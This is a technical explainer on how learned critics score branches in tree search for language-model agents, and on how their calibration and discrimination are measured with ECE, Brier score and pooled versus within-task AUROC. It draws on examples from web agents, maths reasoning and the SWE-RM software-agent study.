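# Calibration of learned critics in tree search for language-model agents

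## What does a critic do in a tree search, and what does its score claim?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as clicking a link, editing a file or typing a command into a text game. After each action, the environment (the website, code repository or game) returns an observation, and the model chooses its next action based on what has happened so far. The model, together with its prompt and sampling settings, is called the policy. The sequence of observations and actions in one attempt is called the trajectory. Much of the research on this subject uses mathematical problems, where each "action" is a line of reasoning and nothing outside the text responds to it. Researchers use the same terms in both settings, but a result from mathematics may not hold for an agent on a website.

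Language models sample their outputs at random, so one policy can take different actions from the same state, and some turn out better than others. Tree search tries several of these actions, follows up the promising ones, and returns to an earlier state when an attempt goes badly. Most environments give no reward until an attempt ends, so the search uses a critic to tell promising unfinished attempts from hopeless ones. A critic is a model, usually another language model, that takes in a partial or finished attempt and returns a number for its prospects. Papers also call critics value functions, verifiers or reward models, and they call a critic that scores every intermediate step a process reward model (PRM).

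### Four ways to search with a critic

The simplest use of a critic is best-of-N, in which the policy produces N complete attempts and the program keeps the one with the highest score. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) did this in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, with 100 solutions to each grade-school maths problem. The critic only chooses among finished attempts, so this method doesn't involve a tree.

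Beam search uses the critic earlier. The program holds a fixed number of partial attempts, extends each by one step in several ways, scores the results, keeps the best few and permanently drops the rest. It therefore compares attempts of equal length. Best-first search keeps every unexplored state in a queue and always explores the one with the highest score next, whether it is one step from the start or six.

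Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds up its own statistics by repeating a loop of four phases, which Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, list as selection, expansion, simulation and backpropagation. The program walks down the existing tree to a promising leaf, adds new actions there, estimates how well they turn out, and passes the result back up to every state along the path. On the way down it chooses the action

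$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left[ Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}} \right]$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated future reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$, $N(s)$ counts visits to the state, $N(s,a)$ counts how often the search has tried that action there, and $c$ is a constant. The square root is large for actions the search has rarely tried, so it does not settle too early on whatever happened to work first. The estimate itself can come from playing the attempt out to its end or from a critic's score for the new state. For agent tasks, 20 to 50 playouts are typical, according to the survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*.

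### One search, step by step

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) applied best-first search to agents that use a web browser. One of its test sets, VisualWebArena, has 910 tasks on working copies of a classifieds site, a forum and a shop. In one task, the agent has to add two kinds of canned fruit from the same brand to a comparison list. Starting from the agent's current page, the search repeats the following cycle.

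1. The program takes the state with the highest priority from the frontier, which is the queue of states awaiting examination, and brings the browser to that page.
2. The critic scores the page. If the score is the best so far, the program records this state as the one to beat.
3. The search stops if the score reaches a threshold $\theta$, or if the program has now examined 20 states.
4. Otherwise, unless the path has reached the maximum depth of 5, the policy proposes what to do next. It generates 20 outputs, and the program keeps the 5 most frequent actions among them.
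5. The program carries out each of the 5 actions and puts the resulting pages in the queue.

When the search stops, the agent goes to the best state found. A full tree with these settings would hold 781 states, so a budget of 20 covers less than 3% of it, and the critic's scores determine which states are covered.

In the fifth step, a new page enters the queue with the score of the page it came from, so five sibling pages enter with the same score. The critic scores each page only when its turn comes. Koh and colleagues chose this arrangement because scoring every page immediately would have required much more backtracking. A browser's back button can lose the scroll position and any text typed into a form, so their program resets the site to its initial state and replays the actions that lead to the page it needs to revisit. Replay is slow, and it fails when an action is irreversible, such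 as placing a real order. Code is easier to rewind. The software agents in *SWE-Search* (Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues, 2024) store their states in a tree of commits, like a version-control system, and return to an earlier one directly.

The critic is a prompted model, OpenAI's GPT-4o in the main experiments. It receives the task, recent screenshots, the agent's earlier actions and the current web address. It is prompted to judge whether the agent has succeeded or failed and, if it has failed, whether it is on the right track. Success counts as 1, failure on the right track as 0.5, and any other failure as 0. The score is the average of 20 sampled judgments, each with its own chain of reasoning.

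Different sets of judgments can produce an average of 0.5. Ten judgments of success and ten of plain failure give 0.5, which would reflect real doubt about whether the task is finished. Twenty judgments of "failure, but on the right track" also give 0.5, but here all the samples agree that the task is unfinished and going well. The middle grade's value of 0.5 is not based on how often such pages lead to success, so the actual rate may or may not be half. Koh and colleagues describe the score both as the expected reward of the current state and as the likelihood that the current state is a goal state. When a task is half done and going well, the likelihood that it is already finished is zero, but the chance that it will be finished may be 90%.

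This critic also wasn't fine-tuned on states paired with their outcomes. Its scores come from a general-purpose model and a grading scheme. Search using these scores raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena and from 15.0% to 19.2% on the text-based WebArena, with larger gains from better critics. These gains show that the scores carry information about which pages to pursue, but they don't establish whether pages scored 0.7 lead to success seven times in ten.

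### Success probability

There is a precise quantity that such a score could estimate. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, train agents in text environments where the only reward is $R = 1$ for completing the task within 40 steps and $R = 0$ otherwise. With no discounting of later rewards, the value of a state $s_t$ under a policy $\pi$ is

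$$V^{\pi}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R \mid s_t] = \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(\text{success} \mid s_t).$$

This is the success probability, the chance that this policy completes the task from this point. The value of an action, $Q^{\pi}(s_t,a)$, is the chance of success if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows its policy afterwards. The value of the state is the average of these action values, weighted by how likely the policy is to take each action. Suppose a policy takes action A a quarter of the time, with an 80% chance of success afterwards, and action B the rest of the time, with a 40% chance. The state's value is then $0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.4 = 0.5$. Taking A raises the chance of success by 0.3, which is the action's advantage in reinforcement learning terms.

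The superscript $\pi$ is there because a state's success probability depends on the policy acting from it. Gao and colleagues note that the values change as the policy learns. A benchmark success rate is the average success probability over the starting states. On VisualWebArena, with five actions and no search, Koh and colleagues measured 18.9% for GPT-4o and 7.6% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which worked from captions instead of images. A critic whose scores were exactly right for the GPT-4o agent would therefore overestimate the Llama agent's chance of success from the starting states by 11 percentage points on average. Search changes the value too. With a critic that always picked A at that point, the agent in the example above would succeed 80% of the time from a state where the bare policy succeeds 50% of the time.

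The chance of success also depends on how many actions remain. The Llama agent's success rate was 9.8% in earlier runs that allowed it 30 actions. Some tasks need more than five actions however well the agent chooses them, so their success probability is zero under a five-action limit. Gao and colleagues include a step counter in the text given to their policy and critic, which lets the critic take the limit into account. The web agent's scoring prompt includes the action history but not the number of actions left.

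The probability of success also depends on the environment, including parts of its state that the agent can't observe, such as the entries in a site's database. If a shop sells out of an item, the screenshots may look the same even though the chance of buying it has dropped to zero. A fuller notation would be $p(h;\pi,b,E)$, the probability of success after the partial trajectory $h$ for policy $\pi$ with $b$ steps left in environment $E$. Critics normally receive only $h$, so the other variables stay implicit.

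One remedy is to give the critic information about the policy. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *$V_0$*, trained a value model to predict how likely a policy is to succeed on a new question, given a list of earlier questions marked by whether that policy got them right. The same critic can then serve several policies, or one policy at several stages of training, without being retrained. The model makes its prediction only at the initial prompt, before the policy has taken a step, so it does not score the branches of a tree.

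### Where trained critics get their labels

To train a critic, researchers need states paired with target numbers, and the choice of target settles what the trained score estimates.

The final outcome is the easiest target to label. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per training problem, marked each right or wrong by its final answer, and trained the critic to predict that mark after every token. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) labels each step with the result of the whole solution. A flawless first step therefore gets a 0 if a later mistake makes the final answer wrong, but similar openings occur in many samples, so the critic learns from both their successes and their failures. If 30 of 100 solutions with a certain opening succeed, the prediction with the lowest training loss for that opening is 0.3, which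 estimates the probability of success for the policy that produced the samples. "Success" here means a matching final answer, which some solutions reach by faulty reasoning.

Rollouts estimate the same quantity more directly. In *Math-Shepherd* (2023), a model called the completer continues from an intermediate step $N$ times. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, and the hard label is 1 if any of them does. If the true success probability is $p$, the hard label equals 1 with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, so with eight continuations a state with a 25% chance of success gets a hard label of 1 about 90% of the time. A critic trained on these hard labels learns something closer to the chance of at least one success in eight tries than to the chance of success in one.

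Running rollouts from every step takes a lot of compute. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces this compute by using binary search to find the first mistake. The procedure runs continuations from the middle of a solution. If at least one succeeds, it looks for the error in the second half; otherwise, it looks in the first. This inference is unreliable on hard problems, because even when a partial solution is correct, eight continuations that each have a 2% chance of success will all fail about 85% of the time.

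Human labels instead record people's judgments of the steps in a solution. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake in a solution, then labelled the steps before it correct and the rest incorrect. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people rate single steps as positive, negative or neutral, and collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to problems from the MATH dataset.

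A critic can also learn from its own estimates of later states, which reinforcement learning calls bootstrapping. In *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search* (Mendes and Ritter, 2025), a search visits a state and scores each of its successors with the current critic. The best of those scores, multiplied by a discount factor, becomes the new target for the state. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, about 1,500 such examples from 50 tasks were enough to train a useful 8-billion-parameter critic. The method needs no record of whether any task was completed. This saves the work of collecting outcomes, but it also means that nothing corrects a starting critic whose scores are too high everywhere.

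Taking the best successor also changes what the critic estimates. In the earlier example, where the actions have values of 0.8 and 0.4, the target would be 0.8 before discounting, although the policy acting alone succeeds half the time. That target suits an agent that will choose the best action, provided the critic can identify it. Gao and colleagues also use the values of successor states as an extra training target, but they average over the actions their policy samples, so their target is still the policy's own success probability.

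Some critics rank actions without estimating a probability of success. Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, ran MCTS on WebShop and on question-answering tasks, and recorded the average result of each action. They reasoned that a limited number of search rounds gives poor estimates of the values but a fair idea of which actions are better. So they paired actions from the best trajectory with the lowest-valued alternative at the same point, and trained a small model to prefer the better action in each pair. An action's score is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under a reference model. This score can be negative or greater than 1, and it cannot be read as a chance of success without further conversion.

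### A correct step and a promising one

Many process reward models (PRMs), including those trained on human labels, predict whether the steps so far are correct. Uesato and colleagues explain that an agent maximising their process-trained critic's score chooses the steps least likely to contain a mistake, whereas one maximising an outcome-trained critic's score chooses the steps most likely to end in a right answer.

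A step's correctness and its probability of leading to success can differ in both directions. *Athena* (2025), a paper on process reward models for problems with images, points out that a strong completer can reach the right answer from incorrect steps and that a weak one can fail from correct steps. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) treats a mistake that is later repaired as a false positive, because the rollout label marks a flawed step as good. That label is wrong for training a critic of correctness but right for estimating success probability, because the policy does tend to recover from that mistake.

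Solution length can also make a critic's score diverge from the probability of success. Lightman and colleagues score a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. Ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60, and twenty give 0.36. The product can only fall as steps are added, while the success probability of a sound solution should climb towards 1 near the end. They used the product to choose among finished solutions. In a best-first search, which compares states at different depths, it would favour shorter paths even when they were no more likely to succeed.

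In practice, the gap between predicting success and judging individual steps can be narrower than the definitions suggest. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Uesato and colleagues found that the predictions of critics trained only on outcomes agreed more closely with human step labels than with the outcomes themselves. They warn that this may be peculiar to the dataset. In grade-school arithmetic, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In a household simulation, by contrast, an agent may reasonably open a cabinet and find nothing useful, which may not change its chance of success.

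### Four uses of one number

Scores are most often used to rank the branches of one search. When the program simply takes the highest-scoring branch, only the order of scores among attempts at the same task matters, so halving every score would not change its choice.

The web agent's search stops when a score reaches $\theta$, so the level of the scores matters as well as their order. Scores that are too high stop the search before the task is finished, while scores that are too low keep it running until the budget is used up, even though the agent has already found the answer. In one example from Koh and colleagues, the search reached its limit of 20 states with a best score of 0.68, then committed to a trajectory that succeeded.

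A third use is to set the sampling budget itself. Zhang and colleagues predict the success rate on a question before any sampling, so that they can sample little on questions the policy nearly always or nearly never solves. They also use these predictions to route questions to the cheapest suitable model. Both decisions require comparisons across tasks and policies, which a ranking within one task cannot support. One part of their training loss rewards the predictor for ordering questions correctly for a given policy, and they prove that adding a constant to all of that policy's scores leaves this part unchanged. A second part, the usual cross-entropy loss, therefore has to set the overall level of the scores, because uses such as risk-aware routing need calibrated probabilities.

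Finally, a system can use a score to decide whether to answer at all, or show it to a user as a statement of confidence. Uesato and colleagues cut the error rate on GSM8K from 12.7% to 2.7% by letting the system abstain on 30% of the questions. To do this, the critic only had to rank doubtful answers below sound ones across all the questions. Telling a user that an answer has a 70% chance of being right is a stronger claim, and it holds only if about 70% of the answers with that score are right.

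## How is the match between critic scores and actual success measured?

No single attempt can show whether 70% was the right estimate, because it either succeeds or fails. A critic is calibrated if, over many states, success rates match its scores everywhere on the scale. If $r$ is the score and $y$ is the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), the condition is

$$\Pr(y=1 \mid r=\alpha)=\alpha \quad \text{for every score } \alpha.$$

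A critic discriminates well if it tends to give higher scores to attempts that succeed than to attempts that fail, regardless of the scores' exact values. A critic can discriminate well without being well calibrated, and vice versa, so researchers usually report at least one metric for each property.

### The metrics

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. The researcher sorts the states into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width, and compares the mean score $\bar r_b$ in each bin with the success rate $\bar y_b$:

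$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\bar r_b-\bar y_b\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of states in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total. A reliability diagram plots the same data, with the mean score of each bin on the horizontal axis and its success rate on the vertical axis. The points for a calibrated critic lie on the diagonal, and points below it are overestimates. The diagram is worth drawing because ECE is an average of absolute gaps, which loses both their direction and their place on the scale.

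The Brier score is the mean squared difference between score and outcome, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (r_i-y_i)^2$. When all the states in a bin have the same score, it splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\bar r_b-\bar y_b)^2}_{\text{calibration part}}+\underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bar y_b(1-\bar y_b)}_{\text{remaining uncertainty}}.$$

The second part shrinks as the critic sorts states into groups that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail. Even a calibrated critic therefore has a Brier score above zero unless it predicts every outcome with certainty.

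Overestimates can end a search early, and they can also cause a system to sample too little. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025), a study of process reward models on mathematics, therefore also reports a one-sided Brier score, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max(r_i-y_i,\,0)^2$, which counts only overestimates. Here $y_i$ is the success rate of several continuations from the state, not a single outcome. With single outcomes, every failure would count as an overestimate, even for a perfectly calibrated critic.

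For discrimination, the usual metric is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr(r_+>r_-)+\tfrac12\Pr(r_+=r_-).$$

Suppose a critic scores 50 states at 0.9, of which 30 lead to success, and another 50 at 0.6, of which 10 lead to success. The success rates are 0.6 and 0.2, so the scores are too high by 0.3 and 0.4, and the ECE is $0.5\times0.3+0.5\times0.4=0.35$. The Brier score is 0.325, of which 0.125 comes from miscalibration and 0.20 from the remaining uncertainty about outcomes within each group.

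Pairing each of the 40 successes with each of the 60 failures gives 2,400 pairs. The success has the higher score in 1,200 of them, and the two scores tie in 1,000. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is $(1200+500)/2400$, or about 0.71.

Changing every score of 0.9 to 0.6 and every score of 0.6 to 0.2 reduces ECE to 0. The Brier score falls to 0.20 because its calibration part is now zero. AUROC stays at 0.71 because the order of the states does not change. Relabelling calibrated the scores but added no information about which states will succeed.

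### Low error from an uninformative critic

In this example, 40 of the 100 states lead to success. A critic that returned 0.4 for every state would have an ECE of zero. Its AUROC would be 0.5, which is chance, and its Brier score would be 0.24, not much worse than the relabelled critic's 0.20. Park and colleagues warn that binned metrics can give good scores to this kind of collapse, because all the predictions fall in one bin, where the average prediction matches the success rate.

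In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) used statistics of the token probabilities along the whole trajectory to predict whether finished attempts by tool-using agents had succeeded. On HLE, a set of very hard exam questions, the confidence that agents stated in words had an ECE of 0.656 and an AUROC of 0.614. The best version of the new predictor cut the ECE to 0.031 but raised the AUROC only to 0.644. Its scores were therefore much better estimates of how often agents succeed on this benchmark, but only slightly better at telling successes from failures.

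### How the bins affect the result

ECE also depends on where the researcher draws the bins. Wide bins can hide errors that cancel out. If 50 states with a score of 0.9 succeed 70% of the time and 50 with a score of 0.6 succeed 80% of the time, two separate bins give an ECE of 0.20. A single bin from 0.5 to 1 gives an ECE of zero, because the mean score and the success rate are both 0.75.

A narrow bin may hold too few states to estimate its success rate. For example, if a bin holds ten states whose score of 0.5 is exactly right, often three, four, six or seven will succeed instead of five, and the gap between score and success rate will average 0.12. These chance gaps can't cancel across bins, because ECE uses their absolute values. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows that the usual estimate of the binned error is too high for this reason, by an amount that can differ between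 models, and proposes subtracting an approximation of the bias.

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) reports that the number of bins that minimizes bias in the ECE estimate grows with the sample size. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) reports that no estimator of squared ECE is consistent without assumptions about the data. An ECE is hard to interpret without its bin count and sample size, and small differences in ECE between two critics may come from the binning.

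Measured calibration also depends on which states are included, because a critic may be calibrated over all the candidates it scores but not over the few that a system selects. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) bases its reliability diagrams for mathematics on the answers that best-of-64 selected, since a user would receive those answers.

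### Telling tasks apart is not telling attempts apart

A search chooses between branches of one task, but researchers often compute AUROC over attempts at many tasks together, which can give a very different value from AUROC within a single task. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the following one. A policy makes ten attempts at an easy task and succeeds in nine, then makes ten at a hard task and succeeds in one. The critic gives every attempt at the easy task 0.9 and every attempt at the hard task 0.1.

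The critic is perfectly calibrated. The ten successes and ten failures form 100 pairs. In 81 of these, the success is on the easy task and the failure is on the hard one, so the success has the higher score. Another 18 pairs are within a single task and are tied, and the last pair is in the wrong order. Ties count as half, so the pooled AUROC is $(81+9)/100=0.90$. Within each task, however, all the scores are equal and the AUROC is 0.5. The critic is therefore useless for choosing a branch, even though its ECE and pooled AUROC are excellent.

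A critic can also have a low pooled AUROC even though it ranks attempts perfectly within each task. For example, a critic might give successes 0.4 and failures 0.3 on the easy task, and successes 0.8 and failures 0.7 on the hard one. It would pick a successful attempt every time on both tasks, but its pooled AUROC would be 0.19. Pooling can therefore rank the worse of two critics for a search above the better one. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) relates such reversals to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group disappears or reverses in the combined data.

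Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the exact relationship:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=\lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}}+(1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of success–failure pairs in which both attempts belong to the same task. In the example of the easy and hard tasks, $\lambda$ is 0.18. It falls quickly as the test set grows. With the same number of attempts at each of 500 tasks, $\lambda$ is at most 1/500, so within-task discrimination has almost no influence on the pooled figure. With one attempt per task, $\lambda$ is zero and the pooled figure contains no information about choosing between attempts.

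Bulut tested how much this matters by reconstructing a published method that predicts, from a language model's internal activity after only a few tokens, whether its answer to a maths problem will be correct. The reconstruction had an AUROC of 0.849 when solutions to different problems were pooled. When only solutions to the same problem were compared, its AUROC was 0.496 after four tokens, and it was statistically indistinguishable from chance at all ten points tested. A simple proxy for problem difficulty that ignored the reasoning reached 0.873 on 192,000 DeepSeek-R1 solutions. The method's early predictions may therefore have mostly reflected which problem the model was solving rather than how well the attempt was going.

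Zhou and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern in five models answering mathematics and science questions. They tested how well certainty scores, which come from the model's own next-token probabilities, rank questions by how often the model gets them right, and how well they rank right answers above wrong ones to the same question. For every combination of model and score, certainty ranked questions better than it ranked answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, within-question AUROC was close to chance under all four scores.

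They then used certainty early in a response to set how many responses to generate for that question, and certainty near the end to weight each response's vote. This method achieved 79.54% accuracy, compared with 78.71% for majority voting over 256 responses, and generated only 17.6% as many tokens.

Scores can sometimes still separate successes from failures when difficulty is held constant. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compares only attempts at questions with identical difficulty scores. Agents' stated confidence still had an average AUROC of 0.78 on agent tasks, and a method that draws on records of past attempts reached 0.84. This control is looser than comparing attempts at the same task, because two questions of equal difficulty can differ in other ways that affect the score. Even so, the result is evidence that confidence in agent settings can reflect more than difficulty.

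Zhou and colleagues compute within-task AUROC for each question and average the values with equal weight. They leave out questions that the model always or never answers correctly, because these contain no success–failure pairs. The average therefore describes only tasks on which selection could make a difference. The measure also requires several attempts at each task, which many agent evaluations don't include.

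### Estimating the true value of a partial attempt

One outcome per state is enough to compute ECE, because each bin averages over many states, but it doesn't show whether the critic was right about a particular state. Suppose half the states with a score of 0.5 are certain to succeed and the other half are certain to fail. The critic is calibrated at that score, but its score is off by 0.5 for every state. A researcher needs several rollouts from the same state to detect this error.

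Park and colleagues measured this match for mathematics. For each question they sampled eight solutions, cut each one off after every step, and generated eight continuations from each cut. A question whose solutions have ten steps therefore needs 640 continuations. They compared the success rates of these continuations with the scores of existing process reward models and found that the models tended to overestimate success.

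These success rates are themselves estimates. If the true success probability is $p$, the share of successes in $m$ independent rollouts has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$:

| Rollouts | Standard error at $p=0.5$ | Standard error at $p=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| 64 | 0.063 | 0.038 |

Quadrupling the number of rollouts only halves the standard error of a branch's estimated success rate. Comparing sibling branches is harder because both estimates are noisy. If one branch has a 50% chance of success and the other 60%, it takes about 200 rollouts from each to reduce the standard error of the estimated difference to 5 percentage points, half the true difference.

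Noise also produces false positives when researchers look for states above a threshold. Bulut counted a partial solution as promising if at least three of four continuations succeeded. A state with a true success probability of 0.5 passes that test 31% of the time. He therefore ran four more continuations in some of these cases and required six successes out of eight, which a state at 0.5 reaches 14% of the time. He also doubled the number of attempts in 148 ambiguous cases, where one to three of the first four had succeeded. In 55 of them, three to five of the eight attempts succeeded, so the ambiguity was not just an effect of small samples.

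Sampling noise in the rollouts raises the Brier score. When researchers compare critic scores with rollout success rates, even a critic that outputs the true success probability $p$ has an expected Brier score of $p(1-p)/m$ on a state with $m$ rollouts. With eight rollouts and $p=0.5$, that is 0.031. Brier scores are therefore not directly comparable between studies that use different numbers of rollouts, or between those that use rollout rates and those that use single outcomes.

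In mathematics, a rollout can start from any prefix because the state is just text, but an agent's state includes its environment, which researchers have to restore each time. In *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026), a paper on agents that repair computer networks, each rollout rebuilds an emulated network, reintroduces the faults, replays the agent's recorded actions up to the chosen point, and then lets the agent continue. With four rollouts per state, estimating the value of every action in 30 runs would have taken 114,520 episodes and an estimated 6,000 GPU-hours. The researchers instead estimated values for a sample of the actions, using 544 continuations.

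Even without resets, the policy may be too slow. *ProAct* (2026), a study of agents in interactive environments such as games, reports that a model with 4 billion parameters took three to six seconds per step. At that speed, 64 rollouts of 20 steps, run one after another, would take about one to two hours for a single state. *ProAct* replaced the model with a policy that picks moves at random, which can play more than 1,000 rollouts of the game 2048 in under three seconds. This gives a precise estimate of the value under random play, but it can't serve as ground truth for the language model's chance of success.

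### The number of tasks sets the precision

An evaluation with 1,000 scored states may contain much less information than 1,000 independent observations would. If researchers label each state with the final outcome of its attempt, a failed attempt of 20 steps contributes 20 failure labels that all record the same failure. Attempts at the same task also tend to succeed or fail together because the task's difficulty affects them all.

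A standard formula from survey statistics gives the size of the effect. With $n$ states, $k$ of them from each task, and a correlation of $\rho$ between outcomes in the same task, the sample is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent states. Take 50 tasks with 20 states each and a correlation of 0.5. The 1,000 states are then worth about 95. The standard error of a 50% success rate is 5 percentage points, not the 1.6 that a calculation with 1,000 independent states would give. Collecting more states from the same 50 tasks would hardly help, since with this correlation the effective sample can never exceed 100.

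Error bars should therefore come from resampling whole tasks, with all their attempts and steps, instead of single states. Bulut used such intervals in a test with 17 maths problems and two models, which examined whether signals from the first 512 tokens improved predictions that already accounted for problem difficulty. AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.85, but the 95% interval for the change ran from −0.054 to +0.167, so the data were compatible with both slight harm and a substantial benefit.

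Pooling by step introduces bias as well as noise. Long attempts contribute more states than short ones, so if an agent's failed attempts tend to run until the step limit, they will dominate the average. Giving each task equal weight avoids this, but the result then describes average performance over tasks rather than over the states a critic scores most often.

### SWE-RM

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) applied several of these metrics to a critic for agents that fix problems in real software repositories. The critic reads a finished attempt, including the final code change, and answers YES or NO when asked whether the agent resolved the issue. Its score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. Because the critic scores finished attempts, the evidence concerns best-of-N selection, not partial attempts in a tree. The main test set was SWE-bench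 Verified, with 500 tasks and 32 attempts at each. The team calculated ECE with ten bins.

The researchers first compared two early critics, A and B. Picking the highest-scoring attempt raised the agent's success rate by 4.7 percentage points with A and 4.5 with B, so the two were practically equal on this measure. But A's AUROC was 0.095 higher, and its ECE was about a third of B's. They then used each critic as the reward in reinforcement learning, where an attempt's score determines how strongly training encourages the agent to repeat it. Training improved steadily with A but became unstable and collapsed with B.

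Selecting the top-ranked attempt can't reveal such differences because mistakes further down the ranking don't affect the choice. In reinforcement learning, though, every attempt's score influences the policy. Shum and colleagues conclude that a critic for training also needs good discrimination and calibration.

The comparison doesn't isolate either property. Both critics learned from 20,000 examples, but A's had two successes for every failure and came from several policies and data sources, while B's had one success for every four failures and came from one outside policy and one source. The AUROC gap is also hard to interpret because the researchers pooled all 16,000 attempts. With 500 tasks, at least 99.8% of the success-failure pairs compare attempts at different tasks, so nearly all of the 0.095 gap must come from those comparisons. Their training method, however, subtracts the average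 reward of the 16 attempts at the same task, which removes any constant difference between tasks. Their plot of scores for eight randomly chosen tasks, with 32 attempts each, gives a more direct clue. In it, A's scores separated successes from failures, while B's overlapped.

Shum and colleagues also argue mathematically that calibrated rewards leave the expected training update unbiased. The critic from the easy and hard tasks is a counterexample. It is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every attempt at a task the same reward, so the expected update is zero. The correct update would make successful attempts more likely.

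Their training experiments show how far calibration and selection can come apart. The researchers held the amount of data fixed and varied the ratio of successes to failures. These are the results for the stronger of their two main agents, Qwen3-Coder-Max, which succeeds on 67.0% of tasks with one attempt:

| Successes to failures in training | AUROC | ECE | Success rate, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
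| 2:1 | 0.755 | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.734 | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.736 | 0.371 | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.742 | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6% |

ECE more than quadruples from the first row to the last, while the success rate after selection changes by 0.4 points, or two tasks out of 500. The training ratio probably explains much of the calibration error. At 1:8, 11% of the training examples are successes, and a critic that predicted this rate for an agent that succeeds 67% of the time would be too low by about 0.56, which is close to the measured ECE of 0.541.

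More training data improved both calibration and selection. A critic trained on 500 examples had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.481, about seven times that of one trained on 100,000. Gains in selection levelled off after about 25,000 examples. When a critic was trained on fewer than 5,000, giving it more attempts to choose from could lower the success rate.

The critic's context length also made a large difference. Increasing it from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens raised the share of attempts the critic could score from 12.5% to 100%, and raised the best-of-32 result from 67.4% to 74.4%.

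Other choices had less consistent effects. Training on attempts from several policies gave a higher AUROC than training on the agent's own attempts or on those of Claude Sonnet 4 alone. For the weaker agent, Qwen3-Coder-Flash, it also gave an ECE of 0.033, compared with 0.148 for the agent's own attempts. For Max, the agent's own attempts gave the better ECE and a selection result 0.8 points higher, a difference of four tasks. Training on SWE-rebench alone gave the highest AUROC for both agents. Adding SWE-smith made calibration worse, but then adding SWE-Gym brought ECE back down. These irregular differences may be partly noise.

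The final critic, SWE-RM, has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time, and learned from about 100,000 attempts. Shum and colleagues compared it with two earlier critics of software agents, the SWE-Gym and DeepSWE verifiers:

| Critic | Flash: AUROC | Flash: ECE | Flash: best of 32 | Max: AUROC | Max: ECE | Max: best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | – | – | 51.6% | – | – | 67.0% |
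| SWE-Gym | 0.776 | 0.223 | 51.2% | 0.752 | 0.283 | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE | 0.758 | 0.124 | 53.2% | 0.740 | 0.139 | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM | 0.783 | 0.051 | 62.0% | 0.768 | 0.047 | 74.6% |

Selection with SWE-RM also gave the best result for a third agent, OpenHands-LM-32B, reaching 48.8% compared with 44.6% for DeepSWE. Two methods that rank attempts by running tests reached 52.6% and 54.6% with Flash.

The SWE-Gym row shows the problem with pooled AUROC in practice. For Flash, the SWE-Gym verifier's AUROC is only 0.007 below SWE-RM's. Yet its selections succeeded slightly less often than a single attempt, while SWE-RM's succeeded 10.4 points more often than a single attempt. A critic whose scores mostly reflected how easy each task was would produce this pattern. The SWE-Gym verifier's limit of 32,000 tokens may also have contributed, since many attempts were probably too long for it to score. Comparing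 within-task AUROC on the attempts that both critics could score would separate the two explanations.

In reinforcement learning, the reward combined SWE-RM's score with the result of running tests. An attempt that resolved the issue earned 1 plus the score, an unfinished attempt earned −0.5 plus the score, and any other attempt earned the score alone. The agent trained with this reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt, compared with 51.8% after training with tests alone. Training with SWE-RM's score alone led to faster progress at first but weaker progress later.

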